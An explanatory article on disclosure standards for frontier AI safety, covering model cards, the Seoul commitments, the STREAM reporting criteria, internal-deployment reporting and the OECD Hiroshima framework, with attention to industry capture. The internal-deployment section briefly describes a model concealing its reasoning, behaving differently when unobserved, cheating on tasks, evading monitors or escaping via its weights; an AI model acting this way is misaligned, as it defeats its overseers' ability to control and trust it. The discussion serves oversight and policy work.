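# Disclosure standards for frontier AI safety practices, and the risk of capture by the firms that report

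## What safety disclosure is and what capture means

Safety disclosure means that AI companies publish how they test their models for dangerous abilities, what the tests found and what safeguards they put in place. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Laws identify these companies by how much computing power they use for training, and sometimes by revenue as well. For years each developer decided alone what to publish and in what form. Several governments and international bodies now want the disclosures to be comparable and open to checking, and the developers themselves supply much of the expertise and some of the money for that work. This raises the worry of capture, in which the firms shape the reporting standard to suit themselves.

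### What the developer knows and others do not

A developer observes its model for months before anyone outside the company uses it. Customers, regulators and the public see only the finished product and whatever documents the company releases. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that developers often do not disclose their training data, the safety problems that arose during development, or the results of internal tests. Outsiders cannot get this information by repeating the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry.

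The gap is widest for internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Once a model is on sale, regulators can learn some things about it even if the company does not cooperate, because users complain, researchers test it and competitors compare it with their own. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a model used only inside the company produces none of this information. The paper also describes a circular problem in the law. To show that a statute covers a company, a regulator needs to know how much computing power the company used and what its systems can do, but it cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the statute applies.

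There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Bengio and colleagues mention intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the models, but add that secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed training data. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) warns that a detailed account of how testers drew out a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker, though a summary of the test scores informs the public. It therefore proposes giving central government authorities the complete information, other developers a more limited version, independent testers what they need for their work, and the public a general summary.

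That is sensible, but a reader of the summary can't tell whether the company cut a passage for safety or out of embarrassment. The stress-test results an outsider would most want to see are those that point to weak safeguards, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to share them.

### Disclosures, standards, audits and rules

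Most of what developers disclose comes in three kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model crosses them. A model report, which companies usually call a system card or model card, is published with a particular model and covers its capabilities, tests and safeguards. An incident report notifies an authority or the public that a model caused serious harm, nearly caused it, or escaped its controls. The UK government's 2023 paper suggested that such a report give the dates, the models involved, the harm done and how the company could have avoided it.

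People often confuse disclosures, disclosure standards, audits and safety rules. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen.

- The sentence in the model report that gives the result is a disclosure.
- A disclosure standard is the shared specification that obliges every developer to report on that test, and settles in what form and to whom.
- In an audit, an outside body goes through records that the public cannot see and checks the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard.
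- A safety rule governs the conduct itself: no release if the model gives more than a set amount of help.

A developer may fully satisfy a disclosure standard by reporting that it ran no tests. A model may be dangerous even if an auditor confirms that the developer's report is accurate. Only the safety rule forbids any conduct, but without disclosure or inspection, nobody outside the company would know that it had broken the rule.

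A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models, whereas an auditor checks the developer's claims. The term "audit" is generally used more loosely. Bengio and colleagues, for example, also apply it to formal reviews of a model's performance and to reviews that a company carries out on itself. Materiality, an idea from securities law, is the rule that a company must disclose a fact if leaving it out of a report could change readers' decisions. The rule matters because no template can list in advance everything worth knowing about a new model.

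### The parts of a reporting system

Any reporting system needs someone to write the template, a firm to fill it in, someone to check the answers, someone to act on them and someone to pay. A public agency, a self-regulatory organisation or a multi-stakeholder body could write the template. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that sets and enforces rules for the firms that fund it, sometimes under a public agency. In a multi-stakeholder body, companies, governments, researchers and civil society all take part in decisions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to clear standards that policymakers develop, and others independently verify the safety claims.

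A hypothetical developer, Tarnfield, shows how a firm can influence each part. Tarnfield tested whether its new model can break into a corporate network without human help. The model succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts in the ordinary set-up, and in 14 of 40 when the engineers gave it better tools and let it retry.

The influence began a year earlier, when the template was being drafted. Two Tarnfield engineers sat on the drafting committee and knew more about such tests than anyone else on it. Under the draft, companies would have reported their best result under any set-up. The engineers objected, fairly, that set-ups differ so much between companies that readers would draw false comparisons, and the committee settled on a box marked "result of cyber evaluation".

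Tarnfield accurately enters 3 of 40 in the box. A materiality rule would also have required the other figure, because a bank would want to know it when deciding whether to give the model access to its systems, but the committee had postponed that rule to a later edition.

Tarnfield then hires an evaluator to check the results and negotiates the contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes possible arrangements ranging from no public mention of a review, to a statement that one took place, to a summary or detailed report. It also describes an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing the purpose and dates of the engagement. Tarnfield insists on that clause. The evaluator reproduces the 14 successes, but the public learns only that a review of cyber capabilities ran for two weeks in March. One argument for such terms is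 that some developers would otherwise refuse outside review.

The regulator is supposed to act on the report, but it has no power to demand test logs because Tarnfield successfully argued against that power when the legislature wrote the law. An official who finds 3 of the 40 results suspiciously low can do little more than write a letter. Tarnfield also pays the evaluator, which would like to be hired again, and covers a fifth of the budget of the body that maintains the template.

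Nobody in this story lies or takes a bribe, and most of the decisions would look reasonable to someone reading the minutes. An inspector who checked only whether Tarnfield had filled in the form correctly would find nothing wrong. The case is invented, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

### A short history to 2024

Today's model reports take one of their names, "model cards", from an early template written largely inside a company. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), eight of whose nine authors listed Google addresses, proposed that every released machine-learning model carry a record of one to two pages. The proposal responded to failures such as commercial face recognition that made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, which came to light only after the products were in use. The card had nine sections, from basic details and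 intended uses to caveats, and centred on performance broken down by group. In a worked example, a card for a smile detector showed that the software wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other people.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* warns that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that cards are unlikely, at least in the near term, to be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. It recommends outside audits and adversarial testing alongside them. *EvalCards* (2025) observes that the model card template predates today's general-purpose models and has a section for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

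Governments became involved in September 2023, when the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The request covered nine areas, including model evaluation, information sharing, security and the monitoring of misuse. The responses were published on 27 October. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The accompanying page of policies also includes Inflection. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published the same day, offered the nine areas as a "potential menu" and left each company to judge which items applied to it. By the definitions above, the exercise produced disclosures but had no disclosure standard and no auditor.

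The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation. Each also voluntarily accepted what amounts to a safety rule, promising not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

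The disclosure clause is weaker. Companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The text lets each company make that judgment. Companies also promised to share more detailed information with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

There was already reason for caution about voluntary promises. Three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a late April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Seoul promises did lead companies to publish safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research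 organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before the summit. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. Compliance was uneven, however. A March 2025 copy of METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. Since then, several jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law.

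### Capture, in two directions

Capture occurs when a rule or an overseer is steered away from the public interest and towards the interest of the firms being overseen. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's stricter definition, quoted in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, also requires that the steering be consistent or repeated, and that the industry intended it and brought it about.

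By that test, helping to write a standard or winning an argument on a committee does not amount to capture. Tarnfield's engineers changed one box on a form. A critic who calls the template captured would have to show that such changes repeatedly favored the company, that they harmed the public, and that the company intended this. Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that observers skip this work and treat a plausible story as proof. Capture does not require corruption, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise stresses that regulated firms often shape rules in subtle and legal ways. Frontier AI has rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources, all of which the legal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names as conditions that make a sector more prone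 to capture.

Firms can capture a standard by making it too weak to constrain anyone, which Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture, or by making it so costly that only large companies can meet it. The economist George Stigler thought firms had good reason to want the costly kind. As Coglianese explains in an essay on Stigler's theory, a company has to share a subsidy with every newcomer to its industry, whereas a barrier to entry keeps newcomers out. This may not describe the technology industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* holds that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely in recent decades to lobby for rules that shut out competitors.

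The two faults can also occur together. Suppose a forty-page form required an outside audit of every answer but did not require firms to report the best result a model had achieved. Tarnfield's smaller rivals could not afford to complete it, and Tarnfield could still report 3 of 40.

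## What developers are asked to report

Researchers and non-profit groups have proposed several reporting templates since 2024. Each had to decide which risks to cover, who should see the details and how much to leave to the developer's judgment.

### Different details for different readers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives three purposes for reporting. Governments, developers and outside experts would hear of new risks sooner. Developers could learn from one another's failures, and would take more care over safety because outsiders could check their claims. Policymakers would know enough about the technology to write workable rules, which was not always the case when early drafts of the EU's AI Act left out general-purpose models.

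Like the UK government's 2023 paper, Kolt and colleagues propose giving different information to different recipients, which they call differential disclosure. Only governments would receive details of development and deployment, such as the training data, the computing power and the plans for upcoming models. Test results, accounts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts. A developer that contributed no reports would receive none, so it could not free-ride on its rivals' disclosures. Kolt and colleagues do not list the general public among the recipients.

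The line between the two kinds of information is blurry, as the paper's list for biology shows. Only the government would receive a list of the biology papers in the training data, but competitors would also learn of a decision to leave dangerous biology papers out, because that counts as a safeguard. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but offer no precise definition, which leaves a company some room to label an awkward fact as a development detail. Three of the paper's ten authors were at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in keeping training details from its rivals, though the scheme would have it give them to the government.

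Kolt and colleagues say that the arrangement also needs a government agency that can keep secrets, understand the technical material, act on it and remain impartial. They admit that governments still have to build this capacity. They leave open when developers should report, for instance a fixed number of days before release or whenever a model crosses some threshold of ability.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

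"Test results" can mean very little, as Tarnfield's 3 out of 40 showed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets out what a developer should say about a test. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It does not fully cover trials that measure how much better people perform with an AI model's help, or exercises in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

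When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it changed a published benchmark on laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret the new score only if the company documents what it changed.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat the test concerns, what scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and a sample question with an answer |
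| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation (drawing out the model's full ability) | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the tools, prompts and effort used |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
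| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, who they were and how long they had, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time available to study the results, and any disagreements |

Some criteria apply only to tests that people grade and others only to tests that an AI model grades, so one test rarely has to meet them all. Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller requirement worth one. Everything has to appear in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores published in a benchmark's original paper unless the report repeats them.

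The three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist by their co-author Luca Righetti, then merged their drafts. They sought comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the team clarified the criteria in response. None of the eight authors lists a frontier developer as an employer, but the companies influenced the text. The team asked leading companies whether the work was reasonable and adjusted the criteria accordingly. It also changed or dropped items that reviewers, including people familiar with the companies' testing, considered sensitive. These changes may well have improved the standard, but readers can't tell from the finished checklist which items were changed or dropped.

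McCaslin and colleagues try to make the standard easier to adopt by providing a three-page template and an example answer for each criterion. They found that a few sentences were often enough. Outsiders can use the checklist without a developer's consent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three model reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard.

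### One test, written up twice

Suppose Tarnfield, the invented developer from the previous section, tests whether its model can help someone fix a failed laboratory procedure. Its model report might contain only this:

> We tested the model on a laboratory troubleshooting benchmark. It scored 41%, below the level of human experts. We conclude that it gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons.

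A version that aims to meet STREAM would be longer:

> This test measures whether the model can work out why a procedure failed, which our advisers regard as a serious obstacle for people without laboratory training who try to produce a known dangerous virus. None of the questions involves a dangerous pathogen, so the test could miss specialist knowledge. Before we began, we told a government institute that a score under 30%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks this skill. Anything higher would lead to more tests. The test has 120 short-answer questions, and an appendix gives one of average difficulty with the model's answer. Two virologists wrote the marking guide and two others checked it. Three more marked every answer without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha 0.79), and we averaged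 their marks. The released version, with every safeguard on, scored 41% over ten runs (95% confidence interval 37–45%) and declined to answer 38 questions in a typical run. We also tested a copy without refusal training or content filters, gave it web search and counted the best of five attempts at each question. It scored 66% over ten runs (62–70%), and 71% in its best run. Twelve virologists with doctorates, whom we recruited through two universities and paid by the hour, averaged 58% (50–66%) with six hours and web access but no AI tools. We conclude that the model could give a novice expert-level help with this step, and we have placed it in our higher risk tier. A score under 30% from the copy without safeguards would have kept it in the lower tier. Better tools may add five points within six months. The safety team had nine working days to study the results before release, and one of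 its six members thought that the test exaggerates the help a novice would get in practice.

Both versions accurately report the 41% score, but the short one leaves out why it was so low. A reader who knows that the model declined 38 questions can work out that it answered about 60% of the other 82 correctly, which is close to the experts' average. Results from the copy without safeguards confirm that the model had the knowledge and mostly withheld it. This matters because many safeguards are fairly easy to get around, and someone who stole the model could remove them.

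The longer version also makes the comparison with experts meaningful. In the short version, "human experts" could mean three chemistry students with ten minutes each. The longer version's confidence intervals for the stripped-down copy (62–70%) and the virologists (50–66%) overlap, so the test shows that the model is about as good as the experts but doesn't prove that it is better. The grading details include Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between graders and reaches 1 when they agree completely. A low value would suggest that the scores depended on who did the marking.

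Finally, Tarnfield set its 30% threshold in advance and told someone outside the company. Otherwise, it could have seen its 66% score and then decided that only scores above 70% were worrying.

A report could get full marks under STREAM even if the model it describes is unsafe, as with any disclosure standard. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

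### Models inside the company

STREAM applies to a document that developers normally publish when they release a model, so it misses internal deployment before release. Anthropic, for instance, made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice all touch on internal use but leave developers considerable discretion over what to report.

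Delaney and colleagues cover two threats. A model might misbehave on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor might misuse, steal or tamper with it. Either could lead to sabotage of the company's research, a catastrophic attack, or the escape of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. For each threat, the developer reports on means, motive and opportunity.

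| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves | Skill at AI research, software and hacking; ability to conceal its reasoning | Behaviour when it appears to be unobserved; cheating on tasks; earlier misbehaviour | The systems it can change; who or what monitors it; results of attempts to defeat the controls |
| An insider misuses it | How much more it helps with weapons than public models do; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff | Background checks; breaches of security rules; the number of people flagged as a concern | Who can use it or copy its weights; logging; approval for sensitive operations |

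The three kinds of evidence stay useful for different lengths of time. A company can argue today that its model isn't capable enough to sabotage anything, but that argument weakens with every new model. Arguments about opportunity last longer if the company keeps testing its own controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a very capable model with wide access would have both the ability and the opportunity to cause sabotage. Motive is hard to measure, however, since models sometimes act as if they share their developer's aims when they don't.

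Under one proposed scheme, a developer would write a safety case, which is a structured argument that internal use of its models is acceptably safe. If a new model or a serious incident undermined that argument, the developer would send the regulator an update within 14 days. It would also report quarterly, to catch small changes that add up. The report would include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion. If the developer left out a type of evidence, it would have to explain why, so that readers could tell whether the omission was deliberate. It would give the regulator details of its defences against insiders in a confidential annex.

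One weakness is that the company only has to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available systems. As public models become more dangerous, a company can justify riskier internal ones without making anything safer. McCaslin and colleagues noticed the same problem in biological testing, where comparison with ever more capable models can hide a worrying level of ability.

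*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* is organised around what outsiders would want to know and what a developer might lose by disclosing it.

| Category | Examples | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; share of internal computing that goes to internal models | Outsiders can spot a jump in ability early | It reveals research strategy and may push rivals to go faster |
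| Use | Tasks given to models; how long they run without human steering | Outsiders can judge how far an accident might spread | It exposes working methods and may attract criticism of thin oversight |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to fool the monitors | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; responses to bad behaviour | Outsiders can see who controls the models and how the company handles problems | It may embarrass the company, or discourage it from looking too closely at itself |

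To address these risks, the paper mainly proposes that developers publish summaries and give the details privately to regulators or trusted evaluators. Information about a new model family could also go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. It also proposes a new report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

For companies unwilling to report everything on the list, the paper proposes four items: the behaviours the developer watches for and its planned responses, how the abilities of internal and public models differ, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. The authors chose these partly because reporting them places little burden on companies. The short list omits how long models work without supervision and how much computing power goes to internal use, though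 both would help an outsider judge how fast a company is automating its research.

The two templates would also cover different models. Delaney and colleagues concentrate on systems riskier than anything the developer has released. The other paper includes any model that does privileged work, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if the public can use it. The wider definition seems better, since a released model with access to the training pipeline can do damage that it could not do in a customer's browser.

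### How companies use AI to build AI

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a framework under which firms would disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 26 October, in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, that the framework would give the federal government a closer look at this work while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

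The case for such a rule is that automated research could speed up progress before anyone outside the company notices. Delaney and colleagues list some ways to measure this automation. A developer could report how much computing power goes to experiments designed and coded by AI models and how much goes to experiments by people. It could compare what it spends on running models for research with what it pays its researchers. It could also give matched tasks to people alone, AI alone and the two together.

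These numbers depend on how each company defines and measures them. To report what fraction of programming tasks a model can solve, a company has to decide what counts as one task and how much human checking is allowed in work it calls autonomous. Staff survey results depend on how the questions are worded and who answers. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, but another company could easily report the same figure and mean something different by it. A disclosure rule would need common definitions to make companies' figures comparable.

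### Borrowing from company accounts

The templates so far list the facts for developers to report. In an older approach, used in company reporting, managers must work out for themselves what their readers need. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft from a non-profit group, applies this approach to AI. It covers any company that develops or uses AI and, like the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire, deals with the company as a whole rather than a single model.

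Partnership on AI's draft shows companies how to report on AI within the sustainability reporting standards they already use, none of which has a dedicated AI topic. Its four parts cover governance, strategy, the management of risks and impacts, and metrics and targets. A company might report which board member oversees AI, what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses such as policing or mental health advice, who pays under its contracts if a system causes harm, and whether executives lose pay when the company breaks its commitments. An investor or business customer could reasonably want all of this information, which STREAM does not cover.

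Materiality determines what goes into the report. Financial materiality covers facts that could influence investors and lenders. Impact materiality covers effects on people, society and the environment, for readers such as governments, academics and civil society groups. The international ISSB standards use the financial test, the Global Reporting Initiative uses the impact test, and the EU's sustainability standards use both.

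The difference is large when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose that Tarnfield is worth $50 billion and has annual revenue of $10 billion. Its model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an outbreak that would cost other people $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year. Shareholders, however, can lose no more than the $50 billion that the company is worth, and they lose it only if someone traces the outbreak to the model. If there is a 1 in 10 chance of that, their expected loss is $5 million a year, or 0.05% of revenue. An accountant could quite properly treat the risk as too small to mention, although the expected harm to everyone else is a hundred times larger. (The figures are invented, and an investor who worries about rare disasters might still want to know.)

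Partnership on AI says the two forms are connected because a company's ability to make money over time depends on its relations with people and society. This is true where victims can sue, customers can leave or regulators can impose fines. In the example, almost none of the harm would come back to the company in these ways. A pension fund with shares across the whole economy would suffer from the outbreak through its other holdings, but the financial test covers only the reporting company's prospects. An investor-only standard would therefore cover lawsuits, lost customers and uninsured liabilities, but would tend to miss the catastrophic risks that prompted safety reporting.

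Partnership on AI's guide to who reads what rates incident reports as a primary source for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, but of limited use to investors. It rates financial filings as a primary source for investors, but of limited use to safety researchers.

Materiality also affects how readers interpret omissions. Partnership on AI tells companies to ignore any requirement in a standard if the resulting information would not be material, since padding can bury the important facts. This is good advice for keeping a report readable, but when a company doesn't mention a risk, readers can't tell whether it looked and found little or never looked. Delaney and colleagues want to prevent this confusion by making companies explain omissions. A safety standard could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to report on a fixed list of items, explain any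 they leave out, and add any material facts the list doesn't cover.

The Social Science Research Council's AI Disclosures Project, led by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss, also takes financial reporting as its model. It mainly wants companies to disclose, in a standard form, the measurements they already use to run and improve their products. The project pays particular attention to commercial pressure on products after release. A test of dangerous abilities before launch would not show, for instance, that a company had tuned its chatbot to keep people talking longer.

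### Trade secrets, attackers and box-ticking

Developers object that detailed reports would give away trade secrets. Differential disclosure addresses much of this concern, since competitors never see the training details. Summaries and delayed publication also help, and McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that companies would not have to reveal proprietary methods. These measures help less when a company mainly fears embarrassment. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from some reports before other developers and experts see them, but they concede that readers might recognise a company from its tests.

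The danger of helping attackers is more serious, because publication can't be undone. Under STREAM, a developer may leave out hazardous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. Delaney and colleagues add that a company deciding what to redact should consider that a misbehaving AI system might read the report. Private sharing can also improve security. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safety filters, and the testers found general-purpose ways around the filters, which the companies used to strengthen their defences. But the public must trust that whoever receives the private information is competent and independent.

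The hardest objection to answer is that reporting could become box-ticking. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. But a developer can still earn half a point for stating that it ran no tests under alternative conditions, and a full point for explaining why. This is fair to a small company with a good reason, but a large company could use the rule to avoid the test that would have produced the 66%.

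A legal duty to publish could make this worse, because a company that must disclose bad results, and may be sued over them, has a reason not to look for them. Kolt and colleagues propose legal protection for what companies report in good faith, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The paper on internal deployments argues that developers have little incentive to mislead anyway, because regulators can later use their written statements against them. This is too optimistic, because a written record deters a company only if someone else can eventually find out what happened, and the same paper acknowledges that outsiders without access to internal models would struggle to do so.

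## The OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework and international uptake

Unlike most of the templates described so far, the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework has government backing. The G7 countries asked for it, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, runs it. Organisations answer a questionnaire about how they manage the risks of AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. Participation is voluntary, so the framework shows how much an international standard can achieve without a legal requirement to report.

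### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The process began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. That December the G7's digital ministers adopted a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In March 2024 they promised a way to monitor who was following the code, and the G7 asked the OECD to develop one.

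Companies helped write the reporting framework's questions. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary by the Italian G7 presidency, says that a G7 working group oversaw the draft, with support from the OECD and advice from businesses, academics, civil society and research institutes. The OECD's page *G7 reporting framework* says the framework was "informed by leading AI developers".

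Between 9 July and 6 September 2024, 20 organisations in 10 countries tested the draft. They included developers of advanced systems, start-ups, universities, and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. This last group could later earn money by helping others fill in the form. Neither account lists the changes that companies requested, so a reader can't tell whether those changes made the questions easier or just clearer.

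The framework opened on 7 February 2025. Its first version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

| Section | What the organisation describes |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How it finds and assesses risks, through testing, incident reports and work with outsiders |
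| Risk management and information security | How it handles security weaknesses, privacy incidents and related risks |
| Transparency reporting | Whether it publishes what its systems can do and where they fail |
| Governance and incident management | Its internal policies, and what it tells the public about managing risk |
| Content authentication | How it lets people know that content comes from AI |
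| Research and investment | Its work on AI safety and on reducing harm to society |
| Human and global interests | How it tries to spread the benefits of AI and help people understand it |

### What the OECD checks

To take part, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another country that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. It submits its answers online, attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and files again at least every 12 months.

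Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD then publishes the report in full and displays the organisation's name and logo under the "HAIP Brand" (short for Hiroshima AI Process). It states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate that the organisation follows the Hiroshima code of conduct.

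Everything submitted becomes public, so the OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential material. The questionnaire therefore lacks a private version for governments, a feature central to the scheme Kolt and colleagues proposed. The OECD may ask for non-public evidence, and it may delist an organisation that gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. But its staff don't verify reports, so someone else would usually have to discover the problem first.

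Tarnfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, would easily pass this procedure. It could truthfully write that it tests every model for dangerous cyber abilities and uses outside evaluators, while linking to a model report that gives only the lower of its two results.

### Who reported in 2025

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, committed to report when the framework opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All 13 reported, although Amazon filed six months after the April deadline. By the end of 2025 the OECD had published 25 reports.

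Bogen and colleagues examined the 24 reports submitted by late November. Nine came from Japan, seven from the United States, and the rest from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees. The others included a South Korean preparatory school and two German firms, KYP.ai and the tiny consultancy Data Privacy and AI.

Meta, xAI and Mistral AI did not report, and neither did any Chinese company. Seventeen organisations served on a task force that advised on the framework's design, but Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them submitted a report. Some may have had no AI systems to report on.

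In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. Its later web pages give the impression that the analysis covered all 25, but five arrived after it came out. In its press release, the OECD (2025) said that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Larger technology companies had more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Watermarks and other technical ways to show where content came from were uncommon outside some large firms. The OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, adds that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.

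These findings describe what organisations wrote about themselves. They also cover only the first round of reports, so they can't show that methods are becoming more sophisticated. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted wide variation between the reports and attributed it partly to the questionnaire's loose structure.

### Why the reports were hard to compare

One stated aim of the framework is to make companies' safety measures comparable. Bogen and colleagues tested this by reading the 24 reports. They also interviewed people who had designed or used the framework and ran a survey that drew 110 responses. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the results reflect the views of people already interested in AI, not those of the wider public or industry.

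The study has ties to the companies it covers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give unrestricted donations to Brookings, and one author, Joshua Meltzer, had joined Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. But its most important findings come from published reports, which anyone can check.

Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), and the rest took a mixed or different approach. A bank comparing two suppliers might therefore find a general testing policy from one and an account of testing a single product from the other.

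The reports also ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list 60 for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI, 28 for Google, 14 for the South Korean school and 10 for Anthropic. Page counts are a poor guide to quality, partly because a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. Some links added detail to an answer, but where a link replaced the answer, readers can no longer see what the organisation reported that year if it later edits the linked page.

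Many of the questions took the form "does your organisation do this?", which invites a company to confirm that it has a policy without giving details. Companies said they protected privacy, for example, but gave little detail on how they removed personal information from training data. They described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones.

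Bogen and colleagues suggest that when questions are this open, the most closely watched companies may give less complete answers than others. Some developers of general-purpose models referred readers to the safety frameworks and system cards they had already written and stayed vague about how their policies worked in practice. Referring readers to existing documents isn't necessarily evasive, since a good model report may contain more than the questionnaire asks for, but it lets each company decide what readers can compare.

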